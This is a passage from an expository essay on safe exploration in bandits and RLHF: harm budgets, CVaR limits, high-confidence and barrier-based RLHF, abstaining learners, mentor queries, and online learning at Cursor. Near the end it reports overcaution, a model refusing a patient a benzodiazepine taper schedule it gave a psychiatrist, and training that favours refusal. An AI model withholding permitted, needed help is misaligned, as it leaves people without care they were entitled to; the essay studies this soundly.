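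One version of SCLTS comes closer to dealing with this problem. After each choice, the learner observes a second number as well as the reward, and the per-round limit applies to the expected value of that number. An operator could then maximize how often users accept replies while keeping a separate measure of safety close to the baseline's. This limit still applies to an average, so it could allow a choice with a small chance of disaster if the second number gave disasters too little weight.

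## Can harm have a budget of its own?

An operator can record harm cost as a number separate from reward, then let the learner maximize reward while a second rule limits harm. Nobody then has to decide how many accepted replies would make up for a deleted file. But the operator does have to decide what the limit applies to. Write C_t for the harm cost in round t. There are four main possibilities:

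| What the limit applies to | Formula |
|---|---|
| The total over T rounds | C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T ≤ B |
| The expected cost of each round | E[C_t] ≤ L |
| The realized cost of each round | P(C_t ≤ L) ≥ 1 − δ |
| The worst outcomes | CVaR_β(C_t) ≤ L |

B is the harm budget, L is a limit the operator chooses, and δ is a small probability. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average cost in the worst share β of outcomes. It equals the minimum of z + E[max(C_t − z, 0)]/β over all real numbers z. With β = 1 it is the expected cost, and as β shrinks toward 0 it approaches the worst possible cost.

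The limits can disagree about the same reply style. The three styles below all have an expected harm cost of 0.1 per conversation:

| Type of harm | Cost when it happens | Frequency | Chance of a cost above 5 | CVaR for the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| Moderate | 10 | 1% | 1% | 10 |
| Severe | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 100 |

An expected-cost limit of 0.1 allows all three styles. A realized-cost limit with L = 5 and δ = 0.1% rules out the style with moderate harm but allows the one with severe harm, because severe harm is rare enough to fit within the permitted 0.1%. A CVaR limit of 20 for the worst 0.1% allows the moderate style and rules out the severe one. A total budget of 2,000 would last about 20,000 conversations on average with any of the styles, but the third severe harm would take the total from 2,000 to 3,000.

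Limiting CVaR comes closest to what most people mean by avoiding disasters, but CVaR is hard to measure. The third style has a 37% chance of causing no harm in 10,000 conversations, in which case the measured CVaR would be zero. An operator who relies on a tail limit therefore needs either a great many results or outside knowledge of what could go wrong.

### A total budget

*Bandits with Knapsacks* (Badanidiyuru, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2013) introduced a general model of bandits with total budgets. Each choice gives a reward and uses up one or more resources. The process stops as soon as the total use of any resource exceeds its budget. Time is also a resource, with a budget of T rounds. The paper's examples involve supplies, such as a shop's stock or an advertiser's money, but harm fits the same model if the operator scales it so that the worst possible harm in one round is 1.

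With a harm budget, the best policy may be a mixture of arms, even when every arm's average reward and harm are already known. Suppose an old style has an average reward of 0.6 and an average harm of 0.01, while a new style has 0.8 and 0.05. The harm budget is 200 units over 10,000 conversations. The old style alone yields a total reward of 6,000 and causes 100 units of harm. The new style alone uses up the budget after about 4,000 conversations, for a total reward of about 3,200. Giving the new style to a random quarter of users and the old style to the rest yields 6,500 and uses the whole budget.

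*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) has a simple formula for these totals, which multiplies a mixture's reward per round by the number of rounds before the first resource runs out. To find the best mixture, *Non-monotonic Resource Utilization in the Bandits with Knapsacks Problem* (2022) uses a linear program. Applied to harm, it chooses a probability p(a) for each arm to maximize

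Σ p(a)·r(a), subject to Σ p(a)·c(a) ≤ B/T and Σ p(a) = 1,

where r(a) and c(a) are the arm's average reward and harm cost. No learner can expect to earn more than T times this maximum. The reason is that the expected share of rounds a learner gives to each arm must itself satisfy the program's conditions.

A learner that doesn't know the averages has to estimate them. The main algorithm that Badanidiyuru and colleagues propose gives each resource a weight, adjusts the weights as it goes, and picks the arm with the highest estimated reward relative to its weighted consumption. It uses upper confidence bounds for rewards and lower confidence bounds for consumption. This makes sense for a shop's stock, but if the resource is harm, the algorithm treats an untried style as harmless until results show otherwise. The budget limits the total harm this can cause, but it doesn't protect the first users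 of a dangerous style.

With K arms, a smallest budget of B, and a best possible expected total of OPT, the algorithm's regret is at most of order

√(K·OPT) + OPT·√(K/B),

ignoring logarithmic factors. In the example with two styles, this comes to about 760 out of 6,500. Badanidiyuru and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. If the budget were 2 instead of 200, the second term would equal OPT and the guarantee would be worthless. Since a cost of 1 is the worst possible harm, an operator who can accept only a handful of such harms gets no useful guarantee from this theory.

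Like a cumulative baseline limit, a total budget also doesn't control who bears the harm.

### Limits on each round

A limit on harm in every round prevents the learner from accumulating unused allowance and using it on one person. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) discusses earlier work on bandits with a safety limit in each round, including a paper by Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019). In the standard version, each choice produces a reward and a separate cost, and the expected cost must stay below a known limit in every round with high probability.

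As with the per-round baseline limits in the previous section, the learner has to predict how a new arm will turn out before anyone receives it. It uses an arm only if the highest plausible value of the arm's expected cost is below L. Among the arms that pass, it can still be optimistic about reward.

Dragazis and Pacchiano argue that a limit on expected cost is not enough when the choice also affects how variable the cost is. They give the example of a drug whose effects become less predictable at higher doses. In their model, a dose g between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward, the cost and the random variation in both. The realized cost stays below L with probability at least 1 − δ if

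g·(c + κ·√(2 ln(1/δ))) ≤ L,

where c is the patient's average cost at the full dose and κ describes the size of the random variation.

Suppose c = 0.2, κ = 0.5 and L = 0.5. Under an expected-cost limit, the learner can give the full dose because 0.2 is below 0.5. But if the variation follows a normal distribution, about 27% of such patients would have a cost above 0.5. With δ = 0.01, the formula limits the dose to 0.29, and only about 0.12% of such patients would then have a cost above 0.5.

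The algorithm estimates c from past ratios of harm to dose, and uses the highest plausible value of c to set the maximum dose. It doesn't need to know a safe arm in advance because a dose of zero causes no harm. It calculates the first dose from the largest possible value of c. If that value is 1, the first dose in the example is 0.20. Regret is of order d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of measurements that describe each patient.

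In simulations with limits from 0.1 to 1, this algorithm exceeded the limit in 0.02% of rounds, compared with 13% to 24% for a baseline that limited only expected cost. Dragazis and Pacchiano acknowledge that the comparison isn't entirely fair, since the baseline wasn't designed to limit realized cost. They had no suitable medical data, so their test on real measurements used batteries, with electric current as the dose and temperature as the cost. They fitted a linear model to about half of those measurements and treated it as the truth, which guaranteed that the algorithm's assumption of linearity would hold in the test.

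A realized-cost limit still allows a share δ of outcomes to exceed it by any amount. With δ = 0.1%, that could be 1,000 out of a million conversations. But the formula can be much stricter than the limit. If the operator knows only that the cost of the severe style in the table lies between 0 and 1,000, a safe value for κ is 500. With L = 5, the formula then allows less than 0.3% of a full dose, even though the style meets the limit at full dose. Partial doses can also be hard to define. Declining to answer might count as a dose of zero, but it's unclear what a quarter dose of a reply about a drug interaction would be.

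### What a budget does to the Gittins index

The Gittins index can take account of a harm budget exactly if the operator limits only expected discounted harm, so that

E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ B.

The method subtracts a penalty λ from the reward for each unit of harm. (In the section on the index, λ was a sure payment.) If the penalty is fixed, this is an ordinary bandit problem in which each reward r becomes r − λc, where c is the amount of harm. The theorem therefore applies, and the operator can rank the arms by a penalized index, which is the Gittins index calculated from r − λc instead of r.

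The operator then looks for a penalty per unit of harm at which the index policy's expected harm is exactly B. No other policy within the budget can earn more reward than the index policy does at that penalty. If one did, it would also earn more after subtracting the penalty for its harm, which would contradict the theorem.

In the earlier choice between an established style and an untested one, with γ = 0.9, suppose each failure of the new style causes 1 unit of harm and the old style causes none. Staying with the old style is worth a total of 6. Trying the new style is worth 6.78 before subtracting the penalty for harm, and its expected harm is 0.7 because it fails with probability 0.7. So the operator should try it if λ is below about 1.11, which is the same as the largest acceptable H in the earlier table. But the operator no longer has to guess how much weight to give harm, because the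 budget determines it.

If the budget is 0.35, however, no value of λ alone makes expected harm equal the budget. Expected harm is 0.7 when λ is below 1.11 and zero when it is above. At 1.11 the two policies are equally good, so the operator can toss a fair coin once at the start to choose between them. Expected harm is then 0.35 and expected reward is 6.39.

*Lagrangian Index Policy for Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (2024) cites a general result of this kind, that a decision problem with one constraint has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state, between at most two choices. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum (2012), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints*, prove a version for bandits with any number of constraints. With W constraints, the operator can reach the optimum by choosing at random, once at the start, among W + 1 rules that each rank the arms by a priced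 index. Separate limits on privacy harm and medical harm, for example, would require at most three such rules. Their ranking method also works for a decision maker with one particular form of risk aversion, but they add constraints only for a risk-neutral one.

The coin toss doesn't make the trial safer for the person who receives it. The actual harm is either 0 or 1, even though the average is 0.35. A budget that holds only on average makes more sense for an operator that runs many separate experiments. With 1,000 independent experiments like this one, total harm would usually be between 320 and 380.

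If the budget is a hard limit on actual harm, an index for each arm is no longer enough. Using one arm leaves less budget for the others, so an arm's prospects can change while nobody is using it. Suppose an operator can try each of three new styles once, with γ = 0.9. Style X would earn 10 and cause 2 units of harm, while Y and Z would each earn 6 and cause 1 unit. With a budget of 3, the best plan is X followed by Y, for a total of 15.4. With a budget of 2, the best plan is Y followed by Z, which earns 11.4, compared with 10 for X alone. The best first choice changes from X to Y although the styles haven't changed, so no index based only on each style's own state can be right in both cases.

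Badanidiyuru and colleagues doubt that any fast method can find the optimal policy for a hard budget in general, even when all the averages are known. A price can still help find a good approximation. *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) considers another hard budget, a fixed total number of plays. Its method finds one price per play at which the plans for the separate arms use the right number of plays in expectation. It then carries out those plans, following a fixed order of priority when several arms are due at once. An operator could limit harm similarly by choosing trials with the priced index and stopping before the next trial could exceed the budget.

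### Training language models with a harm limit

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a language model to maximize a single score learned from people's preferences. In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harm. People compare pairs of replies twice, once for each quality, and the developers train a reward model on the first set of judgments and a cost model on the second. They then adjust the language model to maximize

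E[reward], subject to E[cost] ≤ 0,

while keeping it close to the model they started with. Both averages are over prompts and replies, so this is an expected-cost limit for the whole policy. Safe RLHF offers no guarantee that the trained model will meet it.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added such a guarantee. Their method, HC-RLHF, divides the prompts into one set for training and another for a safety test. During training, the limit applies to the average cost plus a margin for uncertainty, which makes the trained model more likely to pass the test. The method then calculates an upper confidence bound on the model's average cost from m replies to the held-out prompts:

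average cost + t·s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is zero or less, the developers get the new model. Otherwise, the method reports that it found no solution, and they can keep the old one.

Suppose the average cost in the test is −0.05 and the standard deviation is 2. If we accept a 10% probability of error, t is about 1.28. With 4,000 replies, the bound is −0.01 and the model passes. With the same average but only 1,000 replies, the bound is 0.03 and the model fails.

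Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times with a small model and an accepted failure rate of 10%, and never obtained an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 runs without a failure would be about 4%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one. In a separate comparison on 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's replies less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%.

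The guarantee assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. It also covers only the cost model's scores, which could miss a kind of harm that the people who labelled the data didn't recognize. And it applies only to the final model, so it wouldn't protect any users who received replies from intermediate versions during training.

### Keeping every trial within the limit

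Many methods for constrained training penalize harm and adjust the penalty during training. They often exceed the harm limit along the way, because the penalty takes time to increase when a policy causes too much harm. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set a stricter requirement that they call SafeX-RLHF. Every policy that produces replies during training must meet the harm limit, including the slightly altered policies that the algorithm tries only to get feedback.

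They score harmlessness instead of harm, so higher is better. A policy's margin is its average harmlessness minus the required minimum. For a single harmlessness requirement, their algorithm maximizes

average helpfulness + η·log(margin),

where η is a small positive number. The second term is called a log barrier because it falls towards minus infinity as the margin approaches zero. When the algorithm calculates how to change the policy, it gives improvements in harmlessness a weight of η divided by the margin. With η = 0.05, the weight is 0.1 if the margin is 0.5 and 5 if the margin is 0.01. The barrier therefore works like a price on harm that rises before the policy reaches the limit.

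Each iteration has three steps:

1. The current policy generates replies, and evaluators say whether each one is harmless enough. The algorithm estimates the margin from their answers and uses the lower end of the confidence interval, which makes the barrier stronger.
2. The algorithm makes many small random changes to the policy's parameters. For each change, it generates a second reply to the same prompt using the same random numbers, and evaluators compare the two replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. Sharing the random numbers means that the replies differ only where the change affects them, so the comparison is less noisy.
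3. The algorithm combines these comparisons to estimate the best direction for an update, and takes a cautious step in that direction.

The step is short enough that no margin can lose more than half its value. If m is the lower bound on the margin, b is the fastest rate at which the margin could be changing in that direction, and M limits how quickly that rate can itself change, the length of the step is at most

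m / (√(M·m) + 2b).

For m = 0.04, b = 0.2 and M = 0.5, the longest step is 0.074. A step of that length could lower the margin by at most 0.016, less than half of 0.04. If m is 0.01, the longest step is 0.021.

This works only if the first policy is already safe. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the developers know a starting policy that meets every requirement with some margin, such as a model trained on good example replies, and that they know how quickly harmlessness can change with the parameters. They also assume that, near the limit, some change to the parameters always improves every requirement that is close to failing. The algorithm can improve a safe assistant while keeping it safe on average, but it cannot make an unsafe one safe without breaking the limit.

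Under these assumptions, all the policies meet the limit with probability at least 1 − Tδ, where T is the number of iterations and δ is the accepted probability of error in each. To come within about ε of the best possible helpfulness, the number of human judgments must grow roughly as

ε⁻⁸ + d⁵·ε⁻⁷,

where d is the number of parameters being trained. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 256, and doubling d multiplies the second by 32.

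The first experiment used an artificial problem with six states, three actions and three harmlessness requirements. Over ten runs of 2,000 iterations, the algorithm never broke a requirement. The comparison method, which adjusts a penalty on harm, came closer to the best possible reward but broke at least one requirement in about two thirds of its iterations. With 2,000 iterations and a δ of 0.05, however, 1 − Tδ is far below zero, so the theorem gives no guarantee for these runs, and the evidence that they were safe is purely experimental.

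The second experiment used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion parameters. The researchers left those unchanged and trained only eight additional ones. The results over 300 iterations were:

| Method | Final helpfulness (2.39 at the start for SafeX-RLHF) | Iterations that broke the limit | Worst estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeX-RLHF | 2.74 | 0% | +0.025 |
| Price on harm | 2.94 | 43.5% | −0.51 |

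A reward model and a cost model simulated the judgments of 256 evaluators per question, and no people took part. With one harmlessness requirement, training eight parameters takes about 524,000 judgments per iteration and 157 million in a full run. At ten seconds per judgment, people would need about 437,000 hours to do the same work.

Even when the guarantee holds, it covers only each policy's average harm over prompts and replies. Suppose each reply has a harmlessness score between 0 and 1, and the required average is 0.9. A policy that scores 1 on 95% of replies and 0 on the other 5% averages 0.95 and passes, although one reply in 20 is as harmful as the scale allows. Those replies could all go to people asking about medicines. The algorithm could increase its use of a new style that gives dangerous advice only to this group, step by step, without breaking the limit.

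Preventing harm in a particular reply requires a check on that reply. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) describes a check that works while the model is writing. It uses labelled examples of safe and unsafe text to learn a safe region of the model's internal states. Before each new piece of text, the system checks the current state and, if it is outside the safe region, moves it back with as small a change as possible. In tests on three models, this made attacks designed to produce harmful replies less successful and had little effect on the models' scores in a test of general knowledge. Because the safe region depends on the labelled examples, the check may miss a new kind of harm, which is a particular risk when an assistant tries something it hasn't done before.

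## What if one mistake cannot be undone?

A harm budget is little use if the learner has to cause a disaster to discover how harmful a choice is. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example in which caution alone can't help. A learner repeatedly chooses between actions *a* and *b*. In one possible world, *a* gives a reward of 1 every time, while *b* leads permanently to a state where every reward is 0. In another, the effects are swapped. The learner can't tell which world it is in until it tries an action, and that action may trap it in the zero-reward state. Always starting with *a* loses everything in one world, always starting with *b* loses everything in the other, and tossing a coin loses half on average in both.

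Any guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) says researchers have assumed that every error is recoverable, that the learner knows enough beforehand to avoid catastrophe, or that it can ask for help. Classical bandit proofs treat errors as recoverable by limiting rewards to a fixed range. A more recent approach removes the limit on losses but gives the learner an option that is always safe.

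### Commit or abstain

In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study a learner that cannot ask for help. In each of T rounds, it observes an input x (a list of n numbers describing the situation) and either commits or abstains. Committing means following an existing policy, such as an assistant's usual way of answering. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing gives an average reward of at most 1, with no lower limit.

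An input of all zeros represents a completely familiar situation, in which committing is beneficial on average. The distance of an input x from zero, written ‖x‖, measures how unfamiliar the situation is. The average reward from committing, r(x), can change by at most L per unit of distance. If L = 1 and the average reward is 0.5 at zero, it can't be below −1.5 at a distance of 2 or below −9.5 at a distance of 10. This limit on how fast the average reward can change replaces the assumption in most conservative bandit methods that a single trial can lose only a limited amount.

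When a learner abstains, it doesn't find out what committing would have done. But a learner that always abstains misses at most 1 unit of reward per round, so its regret over T rounds is at most T. A regret guarantee is useful only if it is lower than that.

### Why some caution is necessary, and why it can fail

Liaw and Plaut first prove that a learner that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Suppose committing earns r(x) = 1 − L‖x‖ and abstaining earns 0. Committing then has a regret of at least L‖x‖ − 1, so the expected regret is at least L times the average distance ‖x‖, minus 1. This is infinite if the distances are distributed like the losses of 2, 4, 8 and so on in the earlier example, where every value is finite but the average is not. Rules such as UCB1 can have this problem because they try every arm once, however unfamiliar the situation is. Abstaining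 for a fixed number of rounds before the first trial doesn't prevent it.

They also prove that no learner can do well if every input is too unfamiliar. Suppose every input is at distance T, and the learner is equally likely to be in a good world, where committing always earns 1, or a bad world, where it earns 1 − LT. The learner sees the same things in both worlds until it first commits, so whether it ever commits can't depend on which world it is in. If it commits, it has a 50% chance of losing LT − 1. If it never does, it has a 50% chance of missing a total reward of T. With L = 1 and T = 1,000, expected regret is at least 499.5 if the learner ever commits and 500 if it doesn't. Both figures grow linearly with T, so the average regret per round never approaches zero.

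### The trusted region

Between these extremes, some inputs are familiar enough that a mistake would be bad but not disastrous. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm experiments only on those:

1. Draw a ball of radius ln T around the most familiar point, and divide the space into small cubes, called bins, with sides of length w = T^(−1/(n+2)). The bins that touch the ball make up the trusted region.
2. Abstain on every input outside the trusted region.
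3. For an input inside it, look up the average result of earlier commitments in the same bin. Add a margin for luck, which shrinks as results accumulate, and a margin of L·√n·w for differences between inputs in the same bin.
4. If the total is below zero, abstain in that bin from then on. Otherwise, commit and record the result.

The learner is cautious only in choosing the region. Inside it, the learner commits until it has established that committing is harmful, so the first person in each bin may be harmed before the learner has any data from that bin.

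For a million rounds with two numbers per input, the radius is 13.8 and the region contains about 600,000 bins. If L = 1, the average reward in the region could be almost as low as −13.8. If individual results have a standard deviation of 1 and the luck margin is a standard choice, the learner abandons a bin with a measured average of −10 after two commitments, −5 after five, and −1 after 123. The total losses are 20, 25 and 123, so the bin with the smallest loss per commitment causes the largest total loss before the learner stops. If the inputs were spread evenly across the region, each bin would receive fewer than two, so most commitments would be first tries.

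The region also grows with T, the number of rounds. Its radius is 20.7 for a billion rounds, so a larger product may take somewhat larger risks with a single user. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that a long enough series of rounds can make up for any error in their model, because the loss is always finite.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The algorithm's expected regret is at most of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(‖x‖ ≥ ln T),

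where σ measures how much individual results vary. The first term covers mistakes inside the trusted region, and the second covers useful actions that the learner misses outside it.

If we ignore the second term, the logarithms and the constants, the bound on regret over a million rounds is about 32,000 when each input has two numbers and about 870,000 when it has 100. Always abstaining guarantees a regret of at most a million, so with 100 numbers the algorithm's guarantee is barely better. Systems often represent text by hundreds of numbers, and with 500 the bound is 973,000.

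With n = 2, the logarithms weaken the guarantee from 32,000 to about 83 million, which is far worse than the guarantee from always abstaining. The formula doesn't fall below T until T reaches about 10²⁰. The theorem therefore proves that cautious learning eventually works in principle, but an operator can learn almost nothing from it about performance over a realistic number of conversations.

Liaw and Plaut also ran simulations of up to 500,000 rounds in which each input was a single number. They compared their algorithm with a version of UCB1 that uses bins but has no trusted region. When the reward was 1 − |x| and extreme inputs were common, the UCB1 version did very badly, while theirs learned where to commit. When extreme inputs were very rare, or committing was always beneficial, the UCB1 version also did well. The simulations support using a trusted region when unfamiliar inputs are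 both dangerous and common, but the rewards were artificial and changed smoothly by design.

Text may not behave like that. The same question about an adult's or a baby's dose differs by one word, and a system could represent both versions by very similar numbers, but an answer that helps the adult could kill the baby. L would then have to be enormous, which would make the guarantee useless. The algorithm also needs to know L, σ and T in advance.

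### Learning from a mentor

A learner that can ask a mentor, like the Mentee agent described earlier, learns about an action without trying it. The mentor shows the learner what the mentor would do in the current situation. In Kosoy's example with two worlds, seeing a competent mentor act once is enough to learn which action is safe.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that begins with a list of possible worlds, which can be infinite but must include the real one. The agent assigns each world a probability and updates it as evidence comes in. At each step, it takes the most probable worlds until their probabilities add up to more than a threshold β, such as 0.95, and chooses the plan with the best worst-case value across them. It also estimates the value of letting the mentor act, using a world and a mentor policy drawn at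 random from its beliefs. If that estimate exceeds its own plan's value by more than a random margin, the mentor acts instead. Like Mentee, the agent does at least as well as its mentor in the limit, and its probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.

A sufficiently pessimistic agent of this kind will probably never be the first to cause a given disaster, even if its designers can't describe the disaster in advance. For any disaster that hasn't happened yet, there is a hypothetical world identical to the real one except that every reward after the disaster is zero. No evidence can rule this world out, because the two worlds have looked the same so far. If β is high enough, the agent therefore still treats this world as possible and expects to gain nothing from causing the disaster. The same lack of evidence forced the asymptotically optimal agents discussed earlier to keep trying everything.

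The chance that this protection fails is at most (1 − β)/p, where p is the probability the agent first assigned to the imaginary world. If p is 0.001, β has to be at least 0.99999 to limit the chance to 1% or less, and β = 0.95 gives no guarantee. The protection also ends for any kind of event the mentor has already caused. Cohen and Hutter give no limit on the number of questions over a finite period, and the calculations are practical only when the list of worlds is very simple.

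Kosoy's agent does have such limits, but it needs stronger assumptions. The true world must be one of N possible worlds, each with a finite number of states and actions. The mentor can be quite bad but must be "sane", meaning it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and always has more than some minimum chance of taking the best action. The agent samples a world from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and follows the best plan for that world. It takes an action itself only if the mentor would sometimes take that action in every world that is still plausible. Otherwise, it lets the mentor act.

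With a discount factor γ, the agent's total regret is of order (1/(1 − γ))^(3/4), and the number of times it asks its mentor for help is of order (1/(1 − γ))^(1/4). If the weights on all the rounds add up to a million, these are about 32,000 and 32. Regret is measured against the best possible policy, so the agent can become much better than its mentor. But both figures leave out a factor of more than N^1.5, where N is the number of possible worlds. For 100 possible worlds, that factor is over 1,000, which makes the regret guarantee useless at this scale.

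*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) does not rely on a list of worlds. The reward in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the aim is to maximize the product of these probabilities. With a 99.9999% chance in every round, the overall chance of avoiding catastrophe over a million rounds is only 37%. The learner never observes the probabilities and learns only by asking a mentor. The paper's main assumption is that if the mentor's action is safe for one input, it is almost as safe for a similar one.

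This isn't enough by itself. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other has an average risk of catastrophe of one in 40,000. The mentor knows which action is safe, but an answer about one section doesn't help with the others. If the learner asks about only 1,000 sections, it has to guess in the other 9,000 and guesses wrong in about half of them. In a million rounds it makes roughly 450,000 wrong choices, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, any learner whose rate of asking falls to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as T grows.

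They get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Their algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, queries the mentor at random times, and lowers the weights of policies that don't match the answers. It also queries the mentor when the mentor hasn't chosen the proposed action for any sufficiently similar input. The random queries keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

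For a million rounds, the formulas give these figures without their constants and logarithms:

| Numbers describing each input | Questions to the mentor | Added chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 251,000 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 720,000 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 966,000 | 0.93 |

With 100 numbers, the mentor would handle almost every round and the guarantee would still be nearly worthless. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues extend the approach to problems where actions change later situations and the learner must also earn a high reward. They compare the learner with a mentor that starts in the same place and follows its own path, so a learner that falls into a trap can't count as successful. But their regret bound has the same problem. It is about 100,000 for two numbers and 934,000 for 100.

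### When the mentor is busy

At one minute per answer, 251,000 questions would take a person about 4,200 hours. Liaw and Plaut give this kind of demand on a mentor's time as a reason to study learners that don't need one. Even if the rate of asking eventually falls to zero, many questions may arrive at once, and we can't tell how many from a total or an average.

Requests for confirmation became a problem for Waymo's driverless taxis during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops but occasionally ask for confirmation. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests rose so sharply that a backlog formed, and slow responses added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem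 seemed to be a failure of operational management rather than a software fault in the cars.

Something similar could happen to an assistant if a drug recall led thousands of people to ask about the same medicine within an hour. One answer from the mentor might be enough for many of them, but they would all have to wait for it. An operator therefore needs enough mentors for the busiest hour, or a safe response for users who can't wait.

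### When abstaining does harm

Liaw and Plaut give abstaining a reward of 0, as though it left the user no worse off. But a car that stops when it is unsure can block a road. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could be in the way during an earthquake, flood or fire.

Omitting medical advice can also be dangerous. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) introduced a benchmark for medical recommendations that counts failures to prevent harm as well as harmful advice. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites results from this benchmark for 20 language models and four clinical tools. Up to 24.6% of cases had the potential for severe harm, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Omissions include failing to recommend a necessary test, so these figures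 don't measure how often a model deliberately declined to help.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested withholding more directly, with medical questions written as if from a patient or from a doctor. In one case, a patient has taken a high dose of alprazolam for three years, has ten days of pills left and can't see a psychiatrist for six weeks. Stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's model Claude Opus gave a schedule for reducing the dose in all five answers to a psychiatrist but refused to give one in all five answers to the patient, though it warned the patient about the danger and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription.

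Across 22 pairs of questions, all five models that Gringras could compare left out more of the important information when a patient was asking. The average difference was 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.22 when a separate model judged the answers. The paired questions differed in wording and detail as well as in who was asking. Gringras also chose cases in which caution conflicts with good care, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. When the first scoring method found a harmful omission, the second found none 87% of the time. An operator who wanted to record the harm of abstaining would have to resolve such disagreements first.

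If the operator knows how much users lose when the learner abstains, the learner can use that loss instead of valuing abstaining at 0. Suppose a user loses 5 by going without an answer and an average of 2 from the assistant's usual answer. A learner that values abstaining at 0 eventually stops answering, so the user loses 5 instead of 2, while one that values it at −5 keeps answering. But if the loss is unknown and differs between requests, the learner may have no option known to be safe, which is Kosoy's problem again.

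Even when abstaining harms nobody directly, a learner can't always avoid mistakes without abstaining too often. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that, for any α between 0 and 1, a learner facing the worst sequence of T inputs must have either a misclassification error of order T^α or an abstention error of order T^(1−α). With a million inputs and α = 1/4, that is about 32 misclassifications or about 32,000 abstentions that count as errors, ignoring constants.

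Training can push this balance too far towards abstaining. Gringras argues that refusing becomes the best strategy for an unsure model if developers penalize harmful statements heavily and harmful omissions hardly at all. Users' feedback can also lead a learner to avoid acting, as it did with one deployed model.

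## What has happened when assistants learned from their users?

Several companies have published accounts of AI products that learn from live users. These products use reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its past outputs, and none of them ranks its options by a Gittins index. The fastest to learn is from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. Cursor trains its models on users' reactions and sends the updated models back to users within hours.

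### Cursor Tab

Cursor Tab predicts what a programmer will do next and may show the prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the system handles over 400 million requests a day. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a new version and collect the data for the next one. On average, 25 to 33 million requests arrive in that time.

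Jain illustrates the reward with a simple version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The best policy therefore shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. Showing nothing is a way of abstaining, and a reward of 0 is reasonable here because the programmer can keep typing. The real reward is more complicated and depends, for example, on the suggestion's size.

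Cursor trains the model with a policy-gradient method. The model chooses partly at random, and training makes a choice more likely if its reward was positive and less likely if it was negative. On average, the model's parameters θ move in the direction

E[R(s, a)·∇ log π(a | s, θ)],

where s is the state of the code, a is the model's choice, R is the reward and π is the probability the model gave to that choice. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in θ that would raise the logarithm of that probability fastest. Since the formula treats each request separately, Tab faces a contextual bandit problem in which the code is the context and the possible suggestions, including silence, are the arms.

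But this is a policy-gradient method, which, unlike index policies such as the Gittins index and UCB1, gives no bonus to rarely used arms, so the learner tries them only by chance. Suppose a suggestion has a 40% chance of acceptance, so its expected reward is 0.15, and the model's only choice is whether to show it. If a single parameter controls that choice in the usual way, the average push towards showing the suggestion is q(1 − q) × 0.15, where q is the current probability of showing it. The push is about 25 times as strong at q = 0.5 as at q = 0.01, so a good suggestion that the model rarely shows can stay rare for a long time.

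The formula also requires data from the version that Cursor is currently training. After each update, the old data come from a slightly different policy, so Cursor has to deploy the new version to users to collect the data it needs for further training.

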